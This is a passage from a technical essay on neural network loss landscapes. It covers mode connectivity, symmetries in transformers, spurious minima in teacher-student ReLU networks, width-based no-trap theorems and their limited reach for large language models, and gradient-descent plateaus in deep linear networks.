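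The early evidence is weaker than it looked, though. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, examined the training script that Garipov and colleagues released. The script uses the same random seed by default, so running it twice without changing the seed produces two networks with identical starting weights. Tian and colleagues trained a pair of VGG16 networks this way and compared their weights layer by layer. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. For a pair trained with different seeds, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.07. The curve search failed on that pair, and the training loss on the path exceeded 1.15.

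Tian and colleagues conclude that the published curves joined only nearby networks. A script's default setting is not quite enough to prove this, and the failed search is hard to reconcile with the success of Gotmare and colleagues on the same architecture. AutoNEB also proved unreliable. Four runs of its original code on 20-layer ResNets gave paths with peak losses between 0.52 and 1.65, although Draxler and colleagues had not claimed that every run would succeed.

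### Moving one layer at a time

Tian and colleagues propose a more dependable method. It starts from one network and shifts the weights of a few layers slightly towards those of the other. Averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller, so the method rescales them, then trains the network briefly until the loss is low again. It rescales the weights once more and repeats the cycle. The method begins with the layers nearest the input and adds later ones in stages. Moving all layers together worked for a small digit classifier but failed for an 18-layer ResNet.

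On CIFAR-10, this kept the ResNet's training loss at about 0.04 along the whole path, and below 0.006 after extra tuning. Tian and colleagues repeated their three main experiments on at least ten pairs each and got very similar results. They also joined networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, and tested newer architectures such as EfficientNet and a compact vision transformer. From these results they conjecture that all the solutions SGD finds for such a problem may lie in one connected region, though they know of no theory that supports this for these architectures.

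Finding these paths takes a lot of computation. One ResNet path took 21 hours on an H100 processor and the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the training data, whereas each of the networks it joined had needed 30 passes. Low training loss on a path also did not guarantee low test loss, which rose along the ResNet path.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to two models that do not classify images: a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. They changed the order of the layers to suit each architecture and used an Adam-type optimizer for the repair steps. They tested one pair of networks of each kind. Training loss along the path stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion models, compared with a peak of 0.17 on AutoNEB's path, and below 0.09 for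 NanoCLIP, compared with a peak of 6.69. The searches took 59 and 77 hours on one graphics processor.

Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 pictures with each of 41 diffusion models along the path. Pictures from models near the middle generally scored worse on a standard quality measure than pictures from models at the ends, although the training loss was practically the same. Networks along a low-loss path can therefore differ in ways that matter to users, even when their loss is equal.

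### Why the straight line usually fails

Nearly all of these paths have to bend. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) averaged the weights of two large vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The average is the midpoint of the straight line between the two networks. The original networks were right 86% and 83% of the time, while the averaged network was right 0.1% of the time, the same as random guessing.

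A tiny network shows why. Suppose it has one input $x$ and two hidden ReLU neurons, and computes

$$f(x) = a_1\max(0, w_1x) + a_2\max(0, w_2x).$$

With $a_1=a_2=1$, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$, the output is $|x|$. Swapping the two neurons gives $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=1$, which is a different point in parameter space with the same output. Halfway between the two points, both input weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the training examples are $x=1$ and $x=-1$, each with correct answer 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, then the loss along the straight line between the points rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0. Relabelling the neurons of one network moves it to the same point as the other, which removes this barrier.

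This freedom to reorder neurons is called permutation symmetry. A layer with 512 neurons has $512!$ possible orders, about $10^{1166}$, so two separate training runs have practically no chance of producing the same one. Matching methods pair neurons that have similar incoming and outgoing weights, or similar activity, and reorder one network to match the other. Separately trained networks are never exact copies, even after reordering, so this removes much of the barrier but often leaves some.

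Networks that share their early training usually don't need relabelling. Tian and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained one network for a few passes through the data, copied it, and trained the copies separately to the end. A straight line between the finished copies often has low loss. A plausible reason is that the neurons have already begun to specialize by the time of the split, and both copies inherit the same arrangement. The VGG16 pair with a shared seed fits this explanation, since its weights were still closely aligned after full training. Tian and colleagues point out that one of the best-known early demonstrations, on ImageNet, joined two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so it isn't evidence about independent runs.

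Gotmare and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints from the same run. For a VGG16 network trained with ordinary SGD, they found no barrier between checkpoints from around passes 55 and 165, and the training loss fell almost linearly along the line. With warm restarts, which repeatedly raise the learning rate back to its starting value, the line from pass 70 to pass 150 crossed a clear barrier. But neither of those checkpoints was strictly a local minimum, and the bend of a low-loss path between them had a lower training loss than the later checkpoint. Gotmare and colleagues therefore doubted the popular account that each restart moves the network from one minimum to another.

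### Transformers have more symmetries

Reordering neurons does little to align separately trained transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, because their weights can change in more ways without affecting the output. An attention head, for example, uses its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ only through the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. Replacing them with $W_QM$ and $W_KM^{-\top}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the product unchanged. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, can also be rotated without changing the output, provided that all the matrices that read or write it rotate too and the normalization steps are in a suitable form. Two training runs may arrive at unrelated rotations, and averaging their weights is then as destructive as averaging networks whose neurons are in different orders.

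Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, looked for the transformations that best align two networks without changing either network's behaviour. They started from a match based on the weights alone. They then repeatedly picked a network near the middle of the straight line between the two, computed its loss, and adjusted the transformations to reduce it.

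Theus and colleagues aligned separately trained transformers using a method that allows rotations of the residual stream. For small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, this lowered the straight-line barrier from 1.69 to 0.00, compared with 0.45 when they allowed only permutations of the residual stream. For two six-layer GPT-2-type language models, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41, or to 1.58 with permutations alone.

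Li and Shen studied models with up to billions of parameters and adjusted both networks in each pair instead of one. Matching by weights alone hardly helped at this scale. For a pair of 160-million-parameter Pythia models, it lowered the barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04. Using the loss to learn the transformations of one network lowered the barrier to 0.27, and doing so for both lowered it to 0.18. Li and Shen prove that a single combined transformation of one network would have the same effect as adjusting both. The improvement therefore comes from an easier search, and some of the remaining barrier may also be due to imperfect searching.

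| Pair of networks | Source | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformers, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 0.23 |
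| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Li and Shen | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | Li and Shen | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | Li and Shen | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The barrier does not simply grow with model size. Each Pythia pair was trained on almost the same text, with duplicates removed for one of the two models. The barrier between the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which were trained on two different collections, remained larger. For OLMo, a barrier of 1.53 means that perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words, is 52 halfway along the line, compared with about 11 at either end.

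The value of 0.18 for the 160-million-parameter pair somewhat understates the rise in loss along the path, because the standard definition compares the peak only with the two ends. Perplexity starts at 71, drops to 45 a tenth of the way along, climbs to 82, drops again to 48 and ends at 65. From the first dip to the peak, the loss rises by about 0.60. The dips probably appear because Li and Shen used WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, both to learn the transformations and to measure the loss. This let the models along the path, but not those at its ends, adapt to WikiText. Pythia was trained on a much broader collection of text, so these curves don't show the loss that its training was lowering.

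The interpolated models are also less capable than their WikiText loss suggests. On a set of science questions, the original billion-parameter Pythia model scored 83.9% and the aligned, interpolated one scored 64.4%. Li and Shen think a larger budget for learning the transformations might narrow the gap.

Kiss and colleagues found a smaller improvement near the ends of the path in image classifiers. The "mid-interpolation peak" of their title is close to the original networks, and the interpolated networks perform worst at the midpoint. In relabelled networks of sixteen times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. At four times the standard width, moving a twentieth of the way raised it by 0.05 points. Steps of the same length in a random direction did not help. The gains were smaller at thirty-two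 times the standard width than at sixteen. Since the effect is in test accuracy, it doesn't show that the training loss slopes down from one network towards the other.

Li and Shen also cite an extension of this work to mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks. Reordering the experts is another symmetry of these models. Yao and colleagues include them among the models whose solutions, once aligned, can be joined by a straight line with almost no barrier.

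### Networks that no path connects

A researcher can relabel a network's neurons, but gradient descent cannot jump from one labelling to another, so it matters whether a continuous route also exists. In the two-neuron network above, every route between the two labellings crosses a barrier. The weight $w_1$ must pass through zero to get from 1 to −1. When it does, the first neuron outputs nothing, and the second responds to only one of the two examples. The other example has an error of 1, so the loss is at least ½. The best route reaches exactly ½, which is half the peak loss on the straight line.

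One spare neuron removes this barrier. While its output weight is zero, its input weight can move to 1 without changing the loss. Output weight can then shift gradually from the first neuron to the spare one without changing the function. The first neuron's output weight is now zero, so its input weight can move to −1 and it can replace the second neuron in the same way. The second neuron then replaces the spare in the same way, which completes the swap. The loss stays at zero throughout.

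The two-neuron network is the simplest case of a construction in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). With more inputs, the zero-loss solutions of a two-neuron network can form separate pieces that relabelling the neurons cannot join. Zhang and colleagues studied AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, and Muon, a newer one that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. According to earlier theory, each tends towards solutions that are small by its own measure. Zhang and colleagues constructed data for which these tendencies lead to different pieces, so every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½. They also prove that if a two-layer network is wide enough, the solutions within a given optimizer's size limit form one connected set.

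Their experiments with small GPT-2 models found no such separation. Between models of about 30 million parameters trained with the same optimizer, aligned straight lines had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 across five text collections. Adding one bend reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. In a somewhat larger model, a path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution began at a loss of 3.51 and ended at 3.48, and the highest loss they report along it is 3.55. The structure of the weights changed steadily along the path. Disconnected solutions are possible in very narrow networks, but nobody has shown that they occur in language models trained on the same text. Solutions might be disconnected when networks reach their answers by different mechanisms.

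### From a path to a descent

If the loss along a path between two networks never rises more than 0.05 above their common loss, then no barrier higher than 0.05 separates them. Neither network can be in a spurious valley that excludes the other at any loss level above that. Such a path is evidence against the picture of isolated pits, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent would ever follow it.

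On a perfectly level path it would not. If $\phi(s)$ is the position along the path, a constant loss means

$$\frac{d}{ds}L(\phi(s)) = \nabla L(\phi(s))\cdot\phi'(s) = 0,$$

so the gradient is either zero or at right angles to the path. Gradient flow that starts on the path may slide off sideways to a lower loss, but it gets no push towards the other end. Noise from random batches could make SGD drift along the path, though with no preference for the far end.

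Unlike training, the search for a low-loss path starts with both endpoints known. The layer-by-layer method moves the weights towards the destination at every step and uses gradient descent only to bring the loss back down.

If the far end of the path has lower loss, the path slopes down overall and descent may follow it, as in the tilted circle of the first section. A small hump could still stop gradient flow unless there is a way around it. Even a path that never rises does not guarantee that descent will reach the far end, as the two-parameter example from Sun and colleagues showed.

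These experiments also join only networks that trained successfully, so they provide little evidence about where unsuccessful runs end up. If the hump in the middle of the circular landscape had a small pit in its top, all the best solutions would still lie on one connected circle, and a path search between any two of them would succeed. But gradient flow that started in the pit would stay there, at a high loss. Evidence about such traps has to come from bad solutions, or from training runs that might have ended in one.

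*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to this, because it measures how long SGD takes to leave a trap when a better solution exists. The trapped state and the better one differ in rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that the weights capture. Along the lowest path out of the trap, the barrier is only about 0.003. With the batch size fixed at 64 and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, the logarithm of the escape time grew linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, as expected if random noise carries the network over a barrier. The slope of that line gives the barrier that SGD effectively faces, which was far larger than 0.003. One likely reason is that SGD finds the lowest path only by chance, and most of its random movements lead toward higher loss. A trap can therefore be much harder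 to leave than the barrier on the lowest path suggests.

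## Whether extra parameters remove the traps found in small networks

When an ordinary training run ends at a high loss, it is hard to tell whether it is trapped or has reached the lowest loss the network can achieve. Theorists avoid this problem by using tasks where the lowest possible loss is known. They label random inputs with a small "teacher" network, then train a second "student" network on those labels. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, some setting of its weights gives zero loss, so a run that settles above zero has ended in a trap.

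Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied about the simplest case, in which the student computes $\sum_i \max(0, w_i\cdot x)$, the inputs are Gaussian, and the teacher's $k$ weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. They ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished, then used exact computer arithmetic to check that the loss curved upward in every direction at that point and that the curvature could not change quickly nearby. These conditions make the loss higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. This proved that spurious minima exist for every $k$ from 6 to 20 when the student is as wide as the teacher.

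Adding input dimensions does not remove the traps. Safran and Shamir proved that the same traps exist for any number of inputs above $k$, and for nearly all randomly chosen teachers when that number is large. A student with 6 neurons and a million inputs has 6 million parameters and still has the trap, so a large number of parameters is not enough by itself to remove it.

Training also ended in traps more often as the networks grew. Out of 1,000 random starts for each size, 0.3% ended in a trap with 6 neurons, 34.6% with 10, 80.3% with 15 and 94% with 20.

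### What keeps a trap in place

Safran and Shamir published the weights of the six-neuron trap. The teacher's weight vectors lie along the six coordinate axes. Five of the student's neurons nearly match one teacher vector each, with a weight of 0.99 on the correct axis. The sixth has a weight of −0.60 on the remaining axis, where it should have +1. The other five also have a weight of 0.31 each on that axis, which largely compensates for the error.

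The identity $\max(0,z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$ helps explain why this works so well. Reversing a neuron's weights flips the sign of $\tfrac12 z$ but leaves $\tfrac12|z|$ unchanged, so a backwards neuron still computes the second term correctly. The missing half is linear, and the other neurons can supply most of it if their weight vectors tilt slightly. In the trap, the student's weights on the neglected axis add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. Reversing the backwards neuron and straightening the others would remove the error, but every small step in that direction raises the loss.

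The loss in this trap is 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for always guessing the average answer. With 20 neurons, the average trap has a loss of 0.033, but always guessing the average gives about 3.4. As these networks grow, more runs end in traps, but the loss in a trap falls from 2.5% of the loss from guessing the average to about 1%.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that the traps fall into families by the number of backwards neurons. They tracked the dot products between weight vectors instead of every weight, since these are enough to determine the loss when the inputs are Gaussian. They then assumed that all backwards neurons behave alike, as do all correctly aligned ones. For a student as wide as its teacher, this leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns, which *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized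 Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026) lists in full. The losses at the solutions match those at which simulated runs stop. With 17 neurons, those losses cluster near 0.013, 0.024, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.054. With each extra backwards neuron, the rest must compensate more, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

The same pattern appears with leaky ReLU, a variant that lets a small part of a negative input through. With a smooth S-shaped activation, the minima contained no backwards neurons. That fits the explanation above, because reversing such a neuron flips the sign of its whole output, so no part of it is correct. Huang and colleagues also show that SGD on fresh examples follows the same path as gradient flow if the learning rate is small enough, so in that limit sampling noise does not help these runs escape the minima.

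When Huang and colleagues prevented the compensation by forcing the student's 17 weight vectors to stay perpendicular, the families of traps disappeared, but training still failed, with every run ending at a loss of around 0.2. They suggest that neurons need to overlap temporarily to find the teacher's directions.

### Adding one or two neurons

Huang and colleagues simulated gradient flow from 10,000 random starts for student networks with 17, 18 and 19 neurons, trained to match a teacher network with 17. The share of runs that reached the global minimum rose from 13.09% with 17 neurons to 59.29% with 18 and 99.63% with 19.

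| Backwards neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

Runs missing from the table ended in other states.

A short calculation shows why a spare neuron is so useful. Let $r(x)$ be the student's output minus the teacher's, and let $v_m$ be the teacher's weight vectors. At a trap the gradient for each student neuron is zero, which implies $\mathbb{E}[r(x)\max(0,w_i\cdot x)] = 0$. The loss is $L = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[r(x)^2]$, and writing out one factor of $r$ gives

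$$\sum_{m=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\max(0, v_m\cdot x)\big] = -2L.$$

Each term on the left is the slope of the loss as a new neuron grows from zero along one of the teacher's directions. The slopes add up to a negative number, so the loss falls along at least one direction. Adding a neuron to the equal-width student therefore opens a way out of every trap. When Huang and colleagues randomly nudged the weights of trapped students, the students escaped if they had the extra neuron and otherwise returned to the trap.

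However, the wider student has its own traps. Traps with one backwards neuron disappear, but those with two or more remain in a form where the extra neuron is part of the arrangement. The calculation does not rule these out, because it applies to old traps with an idle neuron added.

The traps may be fragile. Huang searched for low-loss paths between trapped states. When the student network was as wide as its teacher, the paths crossed clear barriers, but with one extra neuron the loss in the middle of the path often fell towards the global minimum. Some endpoints had only tiny humps around them. Huang treats this result as exploratory because it depends on numerical details such as the number of points on the path.

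The number of spare neurons needed is less certain. In another comparison by Huang and colleagues, also with 10,000 starts, ordinary gradient descent reached the global minimum in 77.50% of runs with 19 neurons, against 99.48% when the output weights were trainable too. The lower figure would mean that nearly a quarter of runs still fail with two spare neurons, though some of those runs may only have slowed down near saddle points.

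The benefit of a single spare neuron also shrinks as the teacher grows. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, 99.74% of runs succeeded with 8 teacher neurons and 9 student neurons, but only 44.24% did with 19 and 20. Safran and Shamir found no traps with two or more spare neurons, in students of up to 20 neurons. Success may depend on the proportion of spare neurons, but these networks are too small to settle that. No number of spare neurons removes the traps for every target, since the three-unit example from the first section has spurious minima at any width.

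### Flat minima in networks of every size

The networks discussed so far all have one hidden layer. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) proves that spurious minima exist in fully connected networks of any depth, however many parameters or examples there are. The theorem covers networks with a single output and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. The activation must be continuous, must not be a polynomial, and must have a straight segment, as ReLU and most of its variants do. The target must not be a linear function plus a constant, and the loss must have no stationary point away from the correct answers.

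As a small example of the construction, suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 1, 0 and 1, and the network has two ReLU neurons plus an adjustable constant in the output. If the neurons have input weights of 1 and −1 and biases of −2, both output zero on all three inputs, so the network predicts only its constant. The best constant is 2/3, with a mean squared error of 2/9. Small changes to the weights and biases leave both neurons' outputs at zero, and changing the constant increases the error, so this is a local minimum. But the same two neurons fit the data perfectly when both biases and the constant are zero and both output weights are one.

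More generally, one can set the biases so that every neuron stays on the linear part of its activation for all the training inputs. The network is then linear in its input, and so are all networks with nearby parameters, so the best linear fit is a local minimum. The hard part is proving that some other setting does better, which Christof and Kowalczyk deduce from the universal approximation theorem, the result that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function. For an activation with a constant segment, such as ReLU, these minima form a set with at least $m-1$ dimensions in a network with $m$ parameters.

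The result is probably less serious than it sounds. The theorem shows that these minima exist but does not estimate how often training reaches them. Standard starting weights leave most neurons active on some inputs and silent on others, which is far from the setup in the construction. At least in the small example, it is also possible to leave the minimum without raising the loss. While the neurons are silent, their output weights can go to zero without changing the loss. The biases can then go to zero, again without changing the loss, and from there the output weights have a downhill path to the perfect fit. Gradient flow cannot start along this path, because the gradient at the minimum is zero.

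### Enough neurons for every training example

The strongest theorems in favour of width use the same manoeuvre. In a network with one hidden layer, $N$ training examples and at least $N$ hidden neurons, each neuron produces a list of $N$ outputs, one per example. If these lists can combine into any set of $N$ answers, changing the output weights alone can fit the data, and the loss falls all the way because it is convex in those weights. Otherwise, some neuron's list is a combination of the others'. Its output weight can be set to zero, and the others' adjusted to compensate, without changing the loss. Its input weights can then change freely until its list is no longer a combination of the others'.

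Venturi and colleagues proved on this basis that such networks have no spurious valleys. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) extended the result to deep networks with one very wide layer. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the width needed for a stronger property, that all parameter settings below any given loss form one connected piece. Sun and colleagues survey a related theorem about basins, which are bounded regions surrounded by higher loss. All four results assume fully connected layers and a convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy.

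| Theorem | Activation | Width needed for $N$ examples | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venturi and colleagues, one hidden layer | Any continuous function | $N$ | Spurious valleys |
| Nguyen, 2019, any depth | Strictly increasing and unbounded both ways, such as leaky ReLU | More than $N$ in one hidden layer | Spurious valleys |
| Nguyen, 2021, any depth, later layers no wider than earlier ones | Piecewise linear, such as leaky ReLU | $N+1$ in the first hidden layer | Disconnected pieces at any loss level |
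| Basin theorem in Sun and colleagues, any depth | Any continuous function | $N$ in the last hidden layer | Suboptimal basins |

In the worst case, these width thresholds can't be lowered much. Sun and colleagues cite a construction with $N-1$ neurons that has a bad strict local minimum, and Nguyen's 2021 note shows that with $N$ neurons, the parameters below a given loss can form disconnected pieces. Both results use specially chosen data, so narrower networks may avoid these problems on ordinary data.

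None of this removes flat local minima. Sun and colleagues describe an older theorem that was supposed to rule them out for sigmoid networks with at least $N$ neurons. Its proof showed that an arbitrarily small nudge from any point leads to a descending path, but it doesn't follow that no bad local minimum exists. In fact, for any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are target outputs that produce a bad local minimum in arbitrarily wide sigmoid networks.

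A guarantee about gradient descent itself needs another condition. Sun and colleagues give a short argument for a network with one output and squared loss. Let $e$ be the list of $N$ errors and $G$ the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the network's output on each example. Then

$$\nabla L = \frac{2}{N}\,G e.$$

If the columns of $G$ are independent, the gradient can be zero only when every error is zero, so every critical point is a perfect fit. The $N$ columns can be independent only if the network has at least $N$ parameters. In much wider networks, the columns can stay independent throughout training. Nguyen cites several proofs that gradient descent then reaches zero training error, provided every hidden layer is wider than some polynomial in the number of examples and the depth.

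An infinitely wide network is a distribution over neurons. Its output is linear in that distribution, so a convex loss is also convex in the distribution. Huang and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 onwards that training in this limit reaches the global minimum, but note that these proofs offer little guidance on how wide a finite network has to be.

Results that depend on the number of training examples don't apply when the data are effectively unlimited. For that case, Venturi and colleagues proved that with most activations, including ReLU, some data distributions produce spurious valleys at every width. But the valleys lie at low loss. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a random starting point very probably has a path to just above the best loss along which the loss never rises. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the width. This is the result most favourable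 to the first view, because the traps are real but matter less in wider networks.

### Channels that look like minima

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found that some training runs that seem to end in a minimum are still moving along long channels, where the loss keeps falling while some weights grow without limit.

A channel needs at least two neurons. Their input weights become almost equal, $w+\epsilon\Delta$ and $w-\epsilon\Delta$, while their output weights grow in opposite directions in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. The two large outputs nearly cancel, and what remains is the difference between two close values of the activation $\sigma$ divided by a small number, which approximates a derivative. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the pair approaches

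$$c\,\sigma(w\cdot x) + a(\Delta\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

The second term is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that also depends on the input. The two neurons cannot reproduce it exactly with finite parameter values, so the loss can keep decreasing indefinitely.

Martinelli and colleagues calculate that the slope along the channel shrinks as $\epsilon^3$, so when the output weights are ten times larger, the slope is a thousand times smaller. Under gradient flow, each doubling of the weights therefore takes about 16 times as long as the one before. Their solvers never stopped in a channel, but with reasonable computing budgets they never got $1/\epsilon$ above a few hundred.

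Ordinary training gets stuck much earlier because the channel's walls steepen as it flattens lengthwise, with the largest curvature growing as $1/\epsilon^2$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable when a curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so it can't go far into the channel. In a four-parameter example, SGD and Adam found the entrances easily but stalled just inside. A small penalty on large weights would also stop the drift.

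Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with up to three hidden layers on several regression tasks from standard random starts. Training reached channels with substantial probability, more often when the target function was rough. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in the four-parameter example the best solution was at the end of a channel. So a channel can lead to a good solution, but it is a trap if the loss it approaches is higher than the best available elsewhere, even if it contains no minimum.

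This makes it risky to count any point with a tiny gradient as a local minimum. The problem does not affect the traps Safran and Shamir found, because they checked the curvature in every direction and fixed the output weights at 1. Martinelli and colleagues also expect channels in the fully connected layers of large transformers, but have not yet measured how common they are.

### Whether the cure reaches large language models

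In the wide-network theorems, whether a network is overparameterized depends on its size relative to the amount of training data, although people often call large language models overparameterized because they have billions of parameters. During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, at almost every position in its training text, so it has roughly as many training examples as tokens.

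Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models released in 2025, puts the pretraining data at about 36 trillion tokens. The largest model in the family that uses all its parameters on every token has 32.8 billion of them, which gives

$$\frac{36\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{32.8\times10^{9}\ \text{parameters}} \approx 1{,}100\ \text{tokens per parameter}.$$

Some other models have fewer training tokens per parameter. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released the same year, has about 1.04 trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter. That is still far more examples than parameters, so the columns of $G$ cannot be independent. For Qwen3, the conclusion would hold even if every passage in the training data appeared ten times. Counting each 4,096-token stretch as a single example would not change it either, because the model must still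 predict thousands of separate tokens in each stretch.

The width condition fails by much more. The fully connected layers in the Qwen3 model have 25,600 neurons, about 1.4 billion times fewer than there are tokens. The theorems also don't cover attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. They therefore guarantee nothing about pretraining.

Pretraining may avoid traps even if it doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary. In the teacher–student experiments, two spare neurons were often enough for training to succeed, even though the data was unlimited and so no student had more parameters than examples. Success there depended on having more neurons than the target function needed. Nobody knows how many neurons it would take to represent the statistics of human text, but larger models still tend to reach lower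 losses on the same text, which suggests that today's models have no spare neurons in this sense. Venturi and colleagues' result on low-loss valleys may be the closest guide to pretraining, though their theorem is about networks with one hidden layer.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can reverse the ratio, so that parameters outnumber tokens. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 examples with 500 answer tokens each, for a total of 5 million tokens. Updating all 32.8 billion parameters then gives about 6,600 parameters per token. Many developers instead train only a small set of added weights, but 100 million of those would still be 20 per token.

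Whether fine-tuning on a small dataset meets the theorems' conditions depends on the task. The model gives a score to each of about 152,000 possible tokens at every position. Controlling all those scores independently on 5 million tokens would require about 760 billion parameters, more than the model has. Five million is also far more than the number of neurons in any layer. A thousand examples with yes-or-no answers would easily meet both the parameter and width requirements, since there is only one score difference to control per example and a layer has 25,600 neurons. But the width theorems describe fully connected networks, and this model isn't one. The case for a trap-free landscape is therefore strongest for fine-tuning on a small dataset, although no theorem here proves it for a transformer. With so many spare parameters, very different solutions can fit the same examples equally well,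 and the absence of traps would not determine which one training finds.

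## The view that flat regions, not walls, stop gradient descent

The width theorems rule out spurious valleys but don't bound how long gradient descent takes. On the third view, time is the main obstacle. Even when a landscape has no bad minima and a downhill path from every point, the slope can be too small for descent to make progress in practice. A better optimizer can compensate for a small gradient if it still points the right way. But rescaling doesn't help when the gradient barely depends on the function the network is supposed to learn.

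### A landscape with no traps and a very long plateau

Take a linear network with $n$ layers of one neuron each, which has to output 1 when its input is 1. Its loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(1 - w_1w_2\cdots w_n)^2.$$

If $P$ is the product of the weights, the slope of the loss along $w_i$ is $-(1-P)\prod_{j\neq i}w_j$. All the slopes are zero only if $P=1$, where the loss is zero, or if at least two weights are zero, where the loss is ½. In the second case, moving the zero weights slightly off zero lowers the loss if $P$ becomes positive and raises it if $P$ becomes negative. Every critical point with nonzero loss is therefore a saddle.

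The saddle is strict when exactly two weights are zero and degenerate when three or more are. As in the three-weight case described earlier, moving all $n$ weights from the origin to a small value $t$ lowers the loss by only about $t^n$, for any $n$.

Now start every weight at 0.1. By symmetry the weights stay equal under gradient flow, and their common value obeys $dw/dt = w^{n-1}(1-w^n)$. While $w^n$ is small, the last factor is close to 1, and for $n>2$ the solution is

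$$w^{-(n-2)} = 0.1^{-(n-2)} - (n-2)\,t.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero at $t = 0.1^{-(n-2)}/(n-2)$, and the weights rise sharply to 1 at about that time. For $n=2$ the growth is exponential, so the escape takes only about $\ln 10$ units of time.

| Number of weights | Slope along each weight at the start | Escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | about 2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 50 |
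| 6 | 0.00001 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | 12.5 million |

With ten weights, the loss stays above 0.499 until roughly the last 32 of those 12.5 million units, then drops sharply. Until then, the training curve would make the run look stuck. A fixed step size must be below 0.2 to remain stable near the solution, so plain gradient descent needs more than 62 million steps.

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) analyses losses of this form. Its experiments suggest that convergence time can also grow exponentially with depth in some wider linear networks.

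The noise in SGD would not help much here. The gradient on each training example is the error on that example times the same product of the other weights, so the noise is about as small as the average gradient. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so at its usual step size of 0.001 it would cross this plateau in about a thousand steps. The product example is therefore a serious obstacle for plain gradient descent but a minor one for the optimizers that people use on large models.

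### How far the example carries over

The plateau also depends on starting close to the saddle. Doubling the starting weights to 0.2 cuts the escape time for ten weights by a factor of 256, and starting them at 0.5 cuts it to 32 units.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) worked this out for linear networks of any width in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. As the scale $\alpha$ of the starting weights shrinks, the time to leave the origin grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$ with two layers and like $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ with $L>2$ layers, the same power as in the example. But a wide network need not start near the origin. If the starting weights are large enough for the width, a random start is very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle. Below a critical scale, the start is close to a saddle, and wider networks take longer to leave.

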